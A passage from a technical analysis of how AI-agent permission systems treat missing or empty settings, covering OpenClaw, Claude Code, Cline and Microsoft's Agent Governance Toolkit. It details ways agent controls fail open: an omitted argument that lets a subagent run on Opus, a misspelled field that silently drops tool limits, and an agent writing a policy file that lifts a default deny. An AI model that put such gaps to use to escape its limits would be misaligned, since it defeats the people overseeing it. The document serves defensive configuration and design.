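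Missing tests only partly explain the flaw. Two existing BlueBubbles tests contained the comment "Note: empty allowFrom = allow all", followed by an explanation that a test of pairing therefore needed a list with somebody else's number in it. Whoever wrote this had noticed the behaviour, taken it as the rule and worked around it, so more tests by the same person would have confirmed the flaw instead of exposing it.

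The best explanation is a habit of treating an empty setting as one that nobody has switched on, which is also how the length test in Claude Code's sandbox went wrong. Tlon's documentation used to describe an empty `dmAllowlist` as "allow all", until a commit by Miller corrected it to mean that no direct messages are allowed. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes several more cases:

- The Twitch plugin let in anyone who could mention the bot if `allowedRoles` was missing or empty, even when `allowFrom` listed particular users.
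- In one mode, the Telegram channel could skip verifying that messages came from Telegram if the operator hadn't set a secret.
- The voice-call plugin could accept unsigned events from the phone service Telnyx if the operator hadn't set a public key.

In each case, the software ran a check only if someone had supplied the value to check against. This is a natural design for an optional feature but a bad one for access control, where skipping the check lets everyone in.

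A plain membership test would have avoided the Synology flaw, because an empty list contains no users. Mendonca's follow-up fix, *fix(synology-chat): land @bmendonca3 fail-closed allowlist follow-up (#25827)*, added a line that returns `false` for an empty list. The membership test after it would have returned `false` anyway, but the added line makes it clear to later programmers that the result is deliberate.

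An earlier change, OpenClaw's *refactor(synology-chat): centralize DM auth and fail fast startup*, had gone further. It puts all three policies into one function, which gives a separate reason for each refusal: direct messages are disabled, the list is empty, or the sender isn't on it. The plugin now also does not open the channel if the policy is `allowlist` and the list is empty, and it logs a warning that names the field. OpenClaw's *Synology Chat* calls an empty list under this policy a misconfiguration.

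This works well for someone who forgot to fill in the list, since they find out at startup. It works less well for an operator who deliberately removed everyone to revoke access, because they get a warning about a mistake they didn't make. Nobody is admitted in either case, and that operator can set `disabled` instead.

The maintainers also merged the BlueBubbles checks for messages and reactions into one function. Both changes reduce duplication within a plugin, but someone writing a new plugin could still add the same special case. Preventing that would take either a shared function that every channel must use or a common test that runs each channel with an empty list.

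### Missing and empty values in OpenClaw today

OpenClaw's documentation now gives an empty list a different effect in different places:

| Setting | Effect of an empty list |
| --- | --- |
| Synology `allowedUserIds`, under `allowlist` | The channel doesn't start |
| BlueBubbles `allowFrom`, under `pairing` | Unknown senders have to request approval |
| Tlon `dmAllowlist` | Only the owner gets through; others can wait for the owner's approval |
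| Tlon `groupInviteAllowlist` | The plugin automatically accepts only the owner's group invitations |
| `urlAllowlist` for files and images | OpenClaw may fetch from any hostname that other checks permit |

The behavior in the last row is deliberate. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): clarify URL allowlist semantics* explains that an empty or missing `urlAllowlist` sets no limit on hostnames. A list containing only blank entries also counts as missing. To block these URL fetches entirely, an operator should set `allowUrl` to false. The design is coherent, because `allowUrl` grants the access and the list narrows it. But an empty list in Tlon means "nobody", and an operator who expects the same here would remove the hostname limit by emptying `urlAllowlist`.

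OpenClaw also has a separate policy file, `policy.jsonc`, for checking an installation's settings against an organisation's requirements. Every rule is optional, and a check runs only if its rule is present, so an organisation that forgets to write a rule gets no finding on that subject.

The checks that do run handle missing settings much more carefully, using the value that OpenClaw would apply. If a rule requires the sandbox mode `all` and nobody has set a mode, the check counts the mode as `off` and reports a problem. If the record of command approvals is missing or unreadable, the checks that depend on it report missing evidence instead of passing. If a rule requires certain tools to be on the installation's deny list, an empty list fails.

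None of the rules for incoming messages checks who is on a sender list. `allowDmPolicies` checks only whether a channel's `dmPolicy` is one the organisation has approved. The vulnerable Synology configuration set `dmPolicy` to `allowlist`, so it would have passed even though the channel was open to every sender. For command approvals, the `expected` rule does compare allowlist entries with a reviewed set. A similar rule for senders could have caught Tlon's restored names if it checked the list the plugin was using rather than the one in the file.

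## Coding agents: what an omitted tool or server list means

OpenClaw's sender lists determine who can instruct an agent, while the lists in a coding agent's settings mostly determine which tools the agent has, which of them need approval, and which MCP servers it can connect to. In Claude Code, omitting one of these lists can add nothing, remove a limit, or pass on whatever the main conversation has. Cline, another coding agent, has a server list with almost the same name as Claude Code's, but an empty list has the opposite effect in Cline.

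### When no permission rule matches

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if `Bash(aws *)` is a deny rule, an allow rule for `Bash(aws s3 ls)` has no effect.

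When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. Anthropic describes six:

| Mode | What happens to a call that no rule covers |
| --- | --- |
| `default`, also called Manual | File reads in the working directory and a fixed set of read-only commands run. Claude Code asks about most other calls |
| `acceptEdits` | As in Manual, but edits and simple file commands in the working directory also run |
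| `plan` | Edits usually wait until the user approves a plan. Shell commands usually go to a classifier or the user |
| `auto` | Most reads, and edits in the working directory, run. A classifier reviews most other calls |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses whatever it would ask about in Manual |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything runs |

For the Agent SDK, a library for running Claude Code from other programs, Anthropic gives the order of permission checks as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally the program's own callback. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code therefore approves a call before it reaches the allow rules. This rarely changes the result, since an allow rule could only have approved the call too, but it means a short allow list can't restrict an agent in that mode. With `allowed_tools=["Read"]` and `bypassPermissions`, the agent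 can still edit files and run shell commands.

The `allowed_tools` field lists the tools an agent can use without approval. Despite its name, it is not an allowlist, because the agent still has the other tools. Combining it with `dontAsk` comes closer to an allowlist, but the agent can still read files in its working directory, run read-only commands and start other agents, even if `allowed_tools` is empty.

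Unlike other allow rules, `Cd` allow rules restrict where the user can move a session with the `/cd` command. If there are no `Cd` rules, Claude Code asks the user to trust an unfamiliar directory. Once there is a `Cd` allow rule, it refuses any directory that no such rule matches. Similarly, the first entry in a Cisco access list activates the implicit deny. The risk is small because the model can't run `/cd` itself, but entries in the same `allow` list work in two different ways.

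### When the mode itself is missing

When `defaultMode` is omitted, the starting mode depends on how the session starts. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans, and from version 2.1.283 it extended this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual. From version 2.1.302, runs without a user, through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK, also start in Manual. In these runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the calling program approves it.

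Before version 2.1.302, an unattended run with no permission mode set could start in auto mode if it didn't fetch Anthropic's feature flags. Turning telemetry off could stop it from fetching them, so a privacy setting could change the default permission mode.

An invalid value can also behave differently from a missing one. Claude Code ignores `"defaultMode": "auto"` in a project's settings file, which stops a repository from choosing that mode. But it then uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the developer's personal settings. Since the built-in default for interactive sessions is now auto, the ignored line could still override a developer's choice of Manual. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice describes such a session starting in Manual, so the actual behaviour may be safer than this reading suggests.

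### Rules about an argument that the call omits

Deny and ask rules can test a tool's arguments. For example, a company could use the deny rule `Agent(model:opus)` to stop Claude from starting subagents (helper agents for side tasks) on the Opus model. According to Anthropic, a rule like this never matches a call that omits the argument, even if the rule uses a wildcard, as in `Agent(model:*)`.

A subagent with no specified model normally runs on the main conversation's model. If the main conversation uses Opus, Claude can start an Opus subagent by omitting the model argument. Cedar's `share_file` policy failed in the same way.

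A deny rule also can't require an argument. A call can set `isolation` to `worktree` to let a subagent work in its own copy of the code. A deny rule can match any explicit value of `isolation`, but it can't block a call for omitting it. A `PreToolUse` hook could, because it receives the whole call.

Claude Code doesn't accept argument tests in allow rules, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. But this restricts the tests to the rules where a missing argument is most dangerous, as in Cedar.

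Some deny rules look complete and still match nothing:

- Claude Code accepts `Grep(docs/**)` as a deny rule, but the rule doesn't stop the Grep tool from searching `docs`. The author has to write `Read(docs/**)`. Likewise, `Write(docs/**)` has no effect on edits, and the author needs `Edit(docs/**)`.
- Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that tests an MCP tool's arguments. It lists the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts, and in the output of `claude doctor`. Nobody sees that dialog in an unattended run.

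Users are unlikely to notice, because an ineffective deny rule causes no extra prompts or refusals.

### A subagent without a tool list

A developer defines a subagent in a Markdown file that begins with a block of settings. In that block, the optional `tools` field lists the only tools the subagent may use, and the optional `disallowedTools` field lists those it may not. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent with neither field inherits every tool available to subagents, including tools from the MCP servers in the main conversation. Connecting a new database server therefore also gives its tools to every existing subagent without either field.

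The `tools` field restricts which tools a subagent can use, but a misspelled field name can remove that restriction because Claude Code ignores names it doesn't recognise and reports no error in the session. For example, the Agent SDK for Python uses `disallowed_tools` to block tools, and a developer who copies that spelling into a subagent file gets a subagent without the intended restriction. Anthropic says the debug log has named unrecognised fields since version 2.1.296, but a developer is unlikely to check it without already suspecting a problem.

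If no entry in `tools` matches a real tool, Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent and lists the bad entries. Misspelling the field's name, however, removes the limit without any warning.

Other details can widen or narrow a subagent's access unexpectedly:

- Turning on persistent memory gives the subagent the Read, Write and Edit tools. A code reviewer with `tools: Read, Grep` can then change files.
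- An entry such as `Agent(worker)` in `tools` looks as if it limits which agents the subagent can start. That works only when the agent runs as the main session. In an ordinary subagent, Claude Code ignores the part in parentheses.
- `disallowedTools: Bash(git push *)` looks as if it blocks one command, but it removes the whole Bash tool. This mistake is safe, and the subagent's failures will reveal it.
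- If a project subagent's settings block isn't valid YAML, Claude Code skips the file. A subagent from a plugin (an installable package of extensions) still loads, under its file name. If Claude Code can't read any of the fields, the plugin subagent presumably loses its tool limits.

A developer can run a whole Claude Code session as an agent, with that agent's tool restrictions. If somebody deletes the agent's definition before the developer resumes the session, Claude Code shows a warning and continues with the default tools. Refusing to resume would fail closed, but it would also lock the developer out of the conversation.

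### Administrators' lists of MCP servers

Anthropic states that, by default, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server. An administrator can limit this with the `allowedMcpServers` list, and Anthropic distinguishes between a missing list and an empty one. The table compares this field with Claude Code's other lists and with Cline's server list.

| Field | Missing | Empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
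| Claude Code: `permissions.allow` | No call gets advance approval | Same |
| Claude Code: `tools` in a subagent | Inherits every tool available to subagents | A list with no usable entry usually stops the launch |
| Claude Code: `allowedMcpServers` | Every server allowed | None, apart from built-in servers and the organisation's own |
| Claude Code: `deniedMcpServers` | No server blocked | Same |
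| Claude Code: `allowedHttpHookUrls` | HTTP hooks may contact any address | All HTTP hooks blocked |
| Claude Code: `allowedChannelPlugins` | Anthropic's own allowlist applies | All channel plugins blocked |
| Cline: `allowedMCPServers` | No limit on local servers | Same |

Emptying any of Claude Code's administrative allowlists blocks everything that list covers. In Cline, removing the last approved server lifts the limit for the whole team. The names of the two products' server fields differ only in the capitalisation of "MCP", so an administrator who uses both could easily assume that they work alike.

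Matching servers by name is also weak. Cline compares each entry in its list with the server name in the user's configuration. Claude Code can match names too, but Anthropic warns that this isn't a security control, because a user can call any server `github`. Anthropic recommends matching a remote server's address or a local server's start command.

If Claude Code's list of approved servers contains only names, a remote server with an approved name can load. Once the list contains an address, every remote server must match an address, whatever its name. Deleting the last address restores name matching, so removing a permission can allow remote servers that were previously blocked.

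An entry can also omit details such as the port. `https://staging.example.com/*` names no port, so it covers only the standard HTTPS port. This is cautious in an allowlist, but in a denylist it leaves a server on port 8443 of the same machine unblocked. However, a pattern with a wildcard in the host name and no port covers every port. As with the wildcard masks in Cisco's access lists, no single default for the missing detail is safe in both allow and deny rules.

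Claude Code also ignores environment variables when it matches a start command, so an entry for `node server.js` accepts any values for them, including variables that change what code `node` loads. Administrators who need to control those values can define the server themselves in a separate file, `managed-mcp.json`.

If that file is missing, developers can add servers, subject to any allowlist. When the file is present, Claude Code generally loads only the servers it lists, so an empty server map blocks everything developers have added. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code also checked the file's servers against `allowedMcpServers`, but newer versions skip that check for most of them. If an administrator had used the allowlist to block some of those servers, they would start loading after an upgrade, with no prompt or notice.

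An MCP server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction. An allow rule then can't approve calls to that tool, and `dontAsk` mode refuses them. If the server's developer leaves out the mark, the ordinary rules apply.

### How lists from different files combine

Claude Code reads settings from several places, including the developer's personal file, the project's file and the organisation's managed settings. For an ordinary setting, a project's value replaces a personal one, but Anthropic notes that permission rules merge.

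Suppose a developer's personal file allows `Bash(git *)`, which covers every git command. A project's file allows only `Bash(git log *)`, because the team wants Claude only to read the history. The combined policy contains both rules, so Claude can still run every git command without asking. It could also do so if the project's list were `[]`.

The team needs a deny or ask rule, such as an ask rule for `Bash(git push *)`, which takes precedence over any allow rule. That example matches only commands written that way, so it would miss a push written as `git -C . push`. An administrator can instead set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from developers and projects.

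Morph's *Claude Code settings.json*, a third-party guide, incorrectly says that a project's list of allowed tools completely replaces the global one. A team that believed this could write a narrow project list and think it had withdrawn everyone's broader permissions.

Merging has a stranger effect on server allowlists, because a missing list means "everything". Let L be the set of `allowedMcpServers` lists that anyone has written. If no denylist blocks it, a server that is subject to the allowlist loads if

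L = ∅, or some list in L has an entry that matches the server.

| Administrator's list | Developer's list | Servers the developer can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | Missing | Any |
| Missing | One server | That server |
| `[]` | Missing | None |
| `[]` | One server | That server |

The developer's entry narrows access in the second row and widens it in the fourth. As with the sandbox's allowed domains, an administrator's `[]` is not enough to block every server. The administrator also has to set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which discards the other lists. Anthropic tells administrators to set the two together. If they set only `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, no list would apply, and by the rule above every server would presumably load.

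Claude Code applies a repository's allow rules only after the developer has chosen to trust the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules immediately because, as Anthropic explains, they only restrict. This distinction between granting and narrowing fields works well here, since skipping the trust step leaves Claude with fewer permissions than the project's rules would grant.

An organisation can deliver Claude Code's managed settings through the claude.ai console, through device-management software, or as a file on each machine. Claude Code doesn't merge these sources by default. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, it uses the highest-ranked source with at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain, even for settings the chosen source leaves out.

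Suppose a company's file on each machine has a deny rule that stops Claude from reading passwords in `.env`. Later, somebody uses the console to set only a default model. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code takes its policy from there. Deny rules aren't among Anthropic's named exceptions, so the protection for `.env` would disappear. Claude Code gives no warning, though its `/status` command shows which sources it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to combine the sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"`.

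The opposite mistake is possible in auto mode, where writing one rule can remove others. The `soft_deny` setting holds the classifier's instructions about what to block, and Anthropic says to include the text `"$defaults"` to keep the built-in ones. An author who writes only "Never run terraform apply" would apparently add that prohibition but drop the standard ones. Most of the formats in this comparison don't offer an explicit way to keep the defaults, as this marker does.

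### Is inheriting every tool a reasonable default?

Letting a subagent inherit its tools has practical advantages. A new subagent works immediately, and existing definitions don't need editing when someone connects another server or Claude Code gains new tools. Inheritance also doesn't bypass the permission rules. Anthropic explains that when a background subagent needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name.

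That second check is weaker than it sounds, given how few of the planted dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask at all, so the risk of a missing `tools` field depends on the mode:

- In Manual or `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses calls that would need a person's approval. Most of the inherited tools that could do damage then fail. The exceptions are those that an allow rule has already approved, because allow rules apply to the whole session. If the main agent can deploy software without asking, so can a subagent that was only supposed to review it.
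- In auto mode, the classifier checks the subagent's task before it starts, most of its risky actions as it works, and its report at the end.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, there is almost no second check. A reviewer without a `tools` field can edit files, delete most of them, and use every connected server.

The subagent's `permissionMode` setting doesn't solve the last problem. When the main conversation is in `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or auto mode, Claude Code ignores the subagent's setting and uses the main conversation's mode. A reviewer with `permissionMode: plan` would therefore run without prompts under `bypassPermissions`. `tools` and `disallowedTools` still apply, because they determine which tools the subagent has.

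Inheriting everything is defensible for interactive work and for unattended runs that refuse unapproved calls, but it is hard to defend under `bypassPermissions`, where the omitted field may have been the only limit. Many interactive sessions start in this mode, so this combination is probably not rare. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments such as containers, which limits damage to the developer's machine. Isolation doesn't protect an outside service that the agent can reach through an MCP server with valid credentials. Requiring an explicit tool list for subagents in this mode would add one line to each file.

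## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a specification whose default is allow

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, is an open-source set of packages that check an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. It works with many agent frameworks, and its specification explicitly states most of its omission defaults. Most of them are permissive. If no policy is loaded, the agent may do anything, and if a policy has rules but none covers a call, the call normally runs. But the specification requires a denial when the policy engine itself fails.

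### What the draft specifies

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) is a draft specification, dated 16 May, that every version of the toolkit must follow, across five programming languages. A policy is a YAML or JSON file of rules. Each rule has one condition, which compares one attribute of the call with a value. It also has one action: `allow`, `deny`, `audit` (allow the call and log it) or `block` (the same as `deny`). The engine sorts the rules by priority and applies the first one whose condition is true.

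| What is missing or empty | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| No policy loaded | Every call allowed |
| No `defaults` section, or one without an `action` | Calls that no rule matches allowed |
| The attribute that a condition tests | The condition is false, so the rule doesn't apply |
| `allowed_tools` missing or `[]` | Every tool permitted |
| `max_tool_calls` missing | At most 10 tool calls per request |
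| `max_tool_calls: 0` | No tool calls |

The `allowed_tools` list belongs to a second kind of policy object, which the toolkit's framework adapters enforce. An adapter refuses a tool only if the list is non-empty and doesn't contain that tool. If an administrator removes the last approved tool, the agent can therefore use every tool, although setting the call limit to zero blocks all calls. The same check for an empty list caused the flaws in Claude Code's sandbox and OpenClaw's plugins, but in the toolkit this behaviour is documented.

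The toolkit's own checks would probably miss this. Microsoft recommends a warning when a policy lists permitted tools but allows zero calls, which is harmless, but recommends no warning when the tool list is empty. The specification's definition of when one policy is "stricter than" another also leaves out `allowed_tools`. If a base policy permits only `read_file`, and a production policy is the same except that it permits every tool and has a lower token limit, the production policy counts as stricter. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* suggests running this comparison in automated tests.

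Spelling mistakes have a similar effect. The specification requires software to ignore unknown fields silently, so that older versions can read newer policies. A policy with `allowed_tool: [read_file]` therefore loads without an error and permits every tool.

Microsoft's *policy.rs*, the policy engine in version 3.2.2 of the toolkit's Rust package, is even more permissive. It uses a different file format with no setting for the default action, and it always allows a call that no rule decides. Its allowlists block only some of the calls they omit. A rule that permits `data.read` and `data.write` blocks `data.delete`, which begins with the same word, but allows `admin.delete`, and one of the package's tests requires this result. A policy author who wants default deny has to end the file with a rule that denies `*`.

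### Missing attributes and the "strict" sample policy

In the draft, every comparison with a missing attribute is false, including "not equal". A `share_file` rule that denies any audience other than "staff" therefore does not deny a call with no audience, as in Cedar and Rego.

No operator tests whether an attribute exists, and a rule can't negate a condition or combine two. An author therefore can't write a deny rule that targets a missing attribute directly, but can get the same result with two rules in the right order:

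```
rules:
  - name: share-with-staff
    condition: {field: arguments.audience, operator: eq, value: staff}
    action: allow
    priority: 100
  - name: no-other-sharing
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: share_file}
    action: deny
    priority: 90
```

If the audience is missing, the first rule doesn't apply and the second denies the call. But the first rule also matches any other tool with an audience of "staff", so any prohibition that should still apply to those tools needs a priority above 100.

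The tutorial's sample policy for production, `strict.yaml`, shows how hard this format is to use safely. It sets the default action to deny, but its last rule has the action `audit` and matches every call with a tool name. Since `audit` allows the call, any call that the earlier rules don't block goes through, even if it's to a tool nobody considered when writing the file. The default deny applies only if the tool name is empty or missing. The file blocks two named tools, limits tokens and the number of calls, and denies calls with a confidence score below 0.95, but doesn't apply that last check to calls without a score.

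The same file has the opposite problem when the toolkit checks incoming messages. According to the tutorial, one component checks each message using five attributes: the agent, the message, the time, whether the response is streamed, and the message count. No rule in `strict.yaml` tests any of these. If no other attributes are available, every condition is false and the default deny refuses every message, so the agent never runs.

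### First example: a child file cancels the parent's default deny

A project can have a file called `governance.yaml` in its main folder and others in its subfolders. When an agent acts on a path, the engine collects the files from that folder up to the main one and merges them. Suppose a company has these two:

```
# governance.yaml
rules:
  - name: allow-reading
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: read_file}
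    action: allow
defaults:
  action: deny

# services/billing/governance.yaml
rules:
  - name: no-deleting
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: delete_file}
    action: deny
```

The effective default for the billing folder follows from the draft in three steps:

1. The billing file has no `defaults` section, so the engine uses the standard one, whose action is `allow`.
2. The engine puts the rules from both files into one list.
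3. The merged policy's defaults must come from the most specific file, which is the billing file. Its default is `allow`.

| Call | Folder without its own file | `services/billing` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read_file` | Allowed by the rule | Allowed by the rule |
| `delete_file` | Denied by default | Denied by the rule |
| `write_file` | Denied by default | Allowed by default |

The billing team only prohibited something that was already forbidden, but the change allowed every tool that neither file mentions. The other defaults change too. If the main file's defaults limited each request to five tool calls, the limit in the billing folder would become ten.

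A safer merge would keep the parent's value for any field the child leaves out. To do that, the software would have to record which fields the author wrote before it filled in the defaults.

*Proposal* (Siddique, 2026), the April design for folder-level policies, includes outline code in Python. Its merge function returns only the rules, and the evaluator passes them on without either file's defaults. The outline therefore also loses the parent's default deny, although it doesn't show which default replaces it. The Rust engine has no folder merge to compare. The derivation is thus based mainly on the specification's wording, and a particular release could behave differently.

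Two other situations can leave a folder-based policy with no effect:

- If a call has no path, the engine uses the policies that the application loaded directly. An application that relies only on folder files hasn't loaded any, so the call is allowed. A call to send an email might well have no path.
- If a path leads outside the project, the engine must return no policies at all, to stop an attacker from steering it to a policy file elsewhere. The draft doesn't give a default for this case. If a developer applies the ordinary rule for no loaded policy, the engine allows the call.

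### The safeguard for parent deny rules

A child file can replace a parent's rule by defining a rule with the same name and setting `override: true`, unless the parent's rule is a deny rule. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a record of the design decision, explains that a team's file could otherwise cancel an organisation's prohibition. A team that needs an exception has to get it added to the parent file, a loss of flexibility that Microsoft accepts.

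This protects rules but not defaults, so the company in the example could write its default deny as a rule in the main file, denying every tool name at a lower priority than any other rule. In the billing folder, `write_file` would then match that rule before the engine reached the child's default.

The protection also depends on rule names. Suppose the main file denies `delete_resource` in a rule called `no-delete` with priority 200, and a child file allows it in a rule called `dev-cleanup` with priority 300. The names differ, so the merge keeps both rules. The engine checks the child's rule first, finds a match and allows the call. This result contradicts the draft's statement elsewhere that a deny from any source blocks the action. The deny would win under the toolkit's optional "deny overrides" strategy, but the default is highest priority first, which Microsoft kept for backward compatibility.

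A child file can also set `inherit: false`, which discards every file above it, including any deny rules. In one of Siddique's examples, this lets agents in a sandbox folder run shell commands that the organisation's main file forbids. The option contradicts *ADR 0014*, which states that no subfolder's policy can weaken a boundary set at the top.

Who can write these files therefore matters a great deal. Microsoft's *Policy distribution and registries* acknowledges a "trust hole": the toolkit loads any valid YAML policy file on disk without checking a signature. Under the draft's merge rule, a new file in a subfolder could lift the parent's default deny even if it contained only a name. An agent allowed to write files there could create one itself, perhaps because of a prompt injection.

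### Second example: every backend returns an error

The toolkit can also pass a call to an external policy engine, or "backend", such as OPA or Cedar. Under Microsoft's *ADR 0015* (2026), the toolkit tries the rules in the policy file first, then each backend, then the default action. It uses the result from the first backend that returns one without an error.

Suppose a company keeps its restrictions in OPA and Cedar, and its policy file has no rules and no defaults. After a faulty upgrade, neither engine can run. Two clauses of the draft appear to apply:

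- Section 14.3 requires the toolkit to skip a backend whose result contains an error. If all of them return errors, the toolkit must use the default action, which here is `allow`.
- Section 16.1 requires a denial after any unhandled exception, and its list of cases includes errors in communicating with external backends.

Both clauses are mandatory. They are compatible only if an error that a backend reports in its result doesn't count as an unhandled exception. The outcome then depends on how the backend's programmer handled the failure:

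| What the backend does when its engine can't run | Clause | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches the error and reports it in the result | 14.3 | Allow |
| Lets the exception reach the toolkit | 16.1 | Deny |

Catching and reporting an error is less safe here, although it is normally the more careful way to program. It doesn't help if the backend returns `allowed: false` along with the error, because the toolkit skips the whole result.

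Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) lists backend timeouts among the errors that must lead to a denial. It applies this rule to external backends and offers no setting to fail open. The stated reason is that an attacker who could trigger errors could otherwise bypass every control. The fall-through in section 14.3 is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with both this rule and a later warning in the same draft: "Never change the default to fail-open."

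Setting the default action to deny makes the two clauses agree when every backend fails, but it doesn't help when only one fails. If OPA would have refused a call but returns an error, and Cedar then permits the call, the toolkit allows it. Neither clause covers a mistake inside a Cedar policy, because Cedar skips a forbid policy that raises an error and still returns an ordinary decision.

The toolkit consults backends only if no rule in the file matches, so even a working backend can also be bypassed. The logging rule in `strict.yaml` matches every named tool, so a company that added it to keep better records would stop sending calls to those tools to OPA or Cedar.

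### Why the default is allow

The draft doesn't give a reason for its default. When it announced the toolkit, Microsoft emphasised that teams could adopt it gradually, starting with only the policy engine. Siddique lists gradual adoption and no breaking changes among the features of the folder design. A default of allow suits both aims, because a team can install the toolkit on a working agent without changing its behaviour until somebody writes a restriction. The tutorial presents default allow with firm deny rules as a reasonable arrangement, provided that any deny overrides an allow.

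However, Microsoft's own argument about errors counts against this default. *ADR 0013* accepts that failing closed will block some legitimate actions, for Saltzer and Schroeder's reason that people notice mistaken refusals. That reasoning also applies to a missing default or an emptied tool list. The toolkit does follow it in *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, where unknown agents start in a sandbox with minimal access.

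A policy format can support gradual adoption without defaulting to allow when a field is missing. AIP, a format for checking calls to MCP servers, has an explicit trial mode, `mode: monitor`, that logs violations without blocking them. According to SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, the company's gateway denies any call that no rule matches, but each new organisation starts with a rule called "Allow all". Agents work on the first day, as they do with Microsoft's toolkit, but the permission is visible in the list of rules, and deleting that rule closes access.

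### How other agent policy formats treat omissions

Several smaller formats solve the same problems differently. The table also draws on Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, Agent Policy's *Policy Language Reference* and Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, which documents an adapter for Microsoft's toolkit.

| Format | A call that no rule covers | Another omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
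| Microsoft's draft | Allowed, unless the file sets another default | An empty tool list permits every tool |
| Agent Assembly | Apparently allowed, unless a `*` entry forbids unlisted tools | An empty or missing network allowlist permits every site |
| Agent Policy | Ask | A rule without a condition matches every call |
| Strands adapter | Denied | An error in the check raises an exception by default, though the developer can choose to proceed or deny |
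| SecureAuth | Denied, once someone removes "Allow all" | A deny rule still denies if the argument it tests is missing |
| AIP | Denied | An empty tool list is invalid |

The Strands adapter denies by default, unlike the toolkit it connects to. A set of rules containing only prohibitions would let an agent use every tool they don't prohibit under Microsoft's draft, but no tools under the adapter.

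Agent Policy's default of asking is cautious, but it applies only to calls that no rule matches. If an author forgets the condition on an `allow` rule, the rule permits every call that reaches it, and the default doesn't apply to those calls.

In Agent Assembly and AIP, adding a limit on a tool can grant access to it. An Agent Assembly policy can forbid all unlisted tools with a `*` entry. Adding an entry for `shell` that sets only an hourly limit then lets the agent use the shell, because the entry's `allow` field defaults to true. Likewise, an AIP rule that sets only a rate limit for `delete_file` permits that tool, because a rule's action defaults to `allow`.

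Agent Assembly also treats errors differently from missing values. A policy can require a person's approval when an expression is true, and the engine also requires approval if it can't evaluate the expression. But a comparison is false if its argument is missing from the call, so a rule requiring approval for large payments wouldn't apply to a payment without an amount. AIP is stricter. If a rule gives a pattern for an argument, AIP blocks any call without that argument.

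SecureAuth handles errors in the way that would fix much of Cedar's problem. If a condition raises an error, an allow rule is skipped but a deny rule still denies. One of its sample rules blocks Slack messages to any channel outside an approved list:

```
Deny slack_send_*
when !(request.args.channel_id in ["C_GENERAL", "C_DEVREL"])
```

If the agent leaves out `channel_id`, reading it causes an error and the gateway denies the call. As a result, a deny rule can block tools it wasn't meant for. If a rule covers ten tools and only three have the argument it reads, every call to the other seven will fail. SecureAuth's editor reduces this risk by showing how many of the covered tools define each argument.

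A policy author can still undo the protection by testing whether the argument exists. SecureAuth's sample condition for protecting a project's main branch is true if `ref`, the argument that names the branch, is missing or names another branch. An allow rule with this condition permits calls without `ref`, so it would not protect the main branch from any tool that writes there by default.

### The Agent Control Specification

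On 2 June 2026, Microsoft introduced a different policy layer, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which it said the next version of the toolkit would adopt as its policy language. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes ACS as the policy layer for version 5.0, in public preview. Agent OS, the part of the toolkit that the May draft covers, now calls ACS for a decision and enforces that decision.

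An ACS manifest attaches policies, written in Rego or Cedar for example, to any of eight points in an agent's work, such as receiving input, calling the model or calling a tool. Any runtime error produces a denial. If a policy requires human approval for an action and no approval service is available, the program running the agent must block the action. This removes the conflict over failed backends in the May draft.

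None of the manifest sections listed in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* sets a default action, so what happens to a call that no rule covers depends on the policy language. Cedar denies the call, while in Rego the policy author chooses the default. Every policy result must contain a decision, so a Rego policy that returns nothing should count as an error and lead to a denial.

Failing closed on errors doesn't determine what happens when the manifest omits something. Microsoft's sample manifest for an email agent attaches a policy only to the point before a tool call. The other seven points presumably let everything through, since otherwise the agent couldn't start or receive a message. If so, a manifest that omitted the point before a tool call would leave tool calls unchecked. A misspelled point name is less dangerous than a misspelled field in the May draft, because the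 manifest accepts only the eight known names.

ACS doesn't settle the first worked example either. The toolkit still uses a separate set of rules to find and merge the files from different folders before ACS receives them. If that merge dropped a parent's restriction, ACS would receive a valid manifest without it, and no error would cause ACS to fail closed.

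## When the policy check gives no answer

If the policy decision point is down, cut off from the network or too slow to respond, it can't decide a call even if the policy is complete. The software that requested the decision must then use a default, such as Kubernetes' `failurePolicy` or the conflicting rules for backend errors in Microsoft's toolkit. The most detailed measurements of such failures come from Oathpost, a system that checks agents' tool calls.

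### Modes and fail modes in Oathpost

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a development version of Oathpost by breaking the services it depends on. Oathpost's client library wraps each of an agent's tools, so every call goes to the decision point first. The decision point evaluates the policy with two separate engines, which must agree, and writes its decision to a database before it answers. If it can't do this, it normally returns an HTTP 503 error and no decision.

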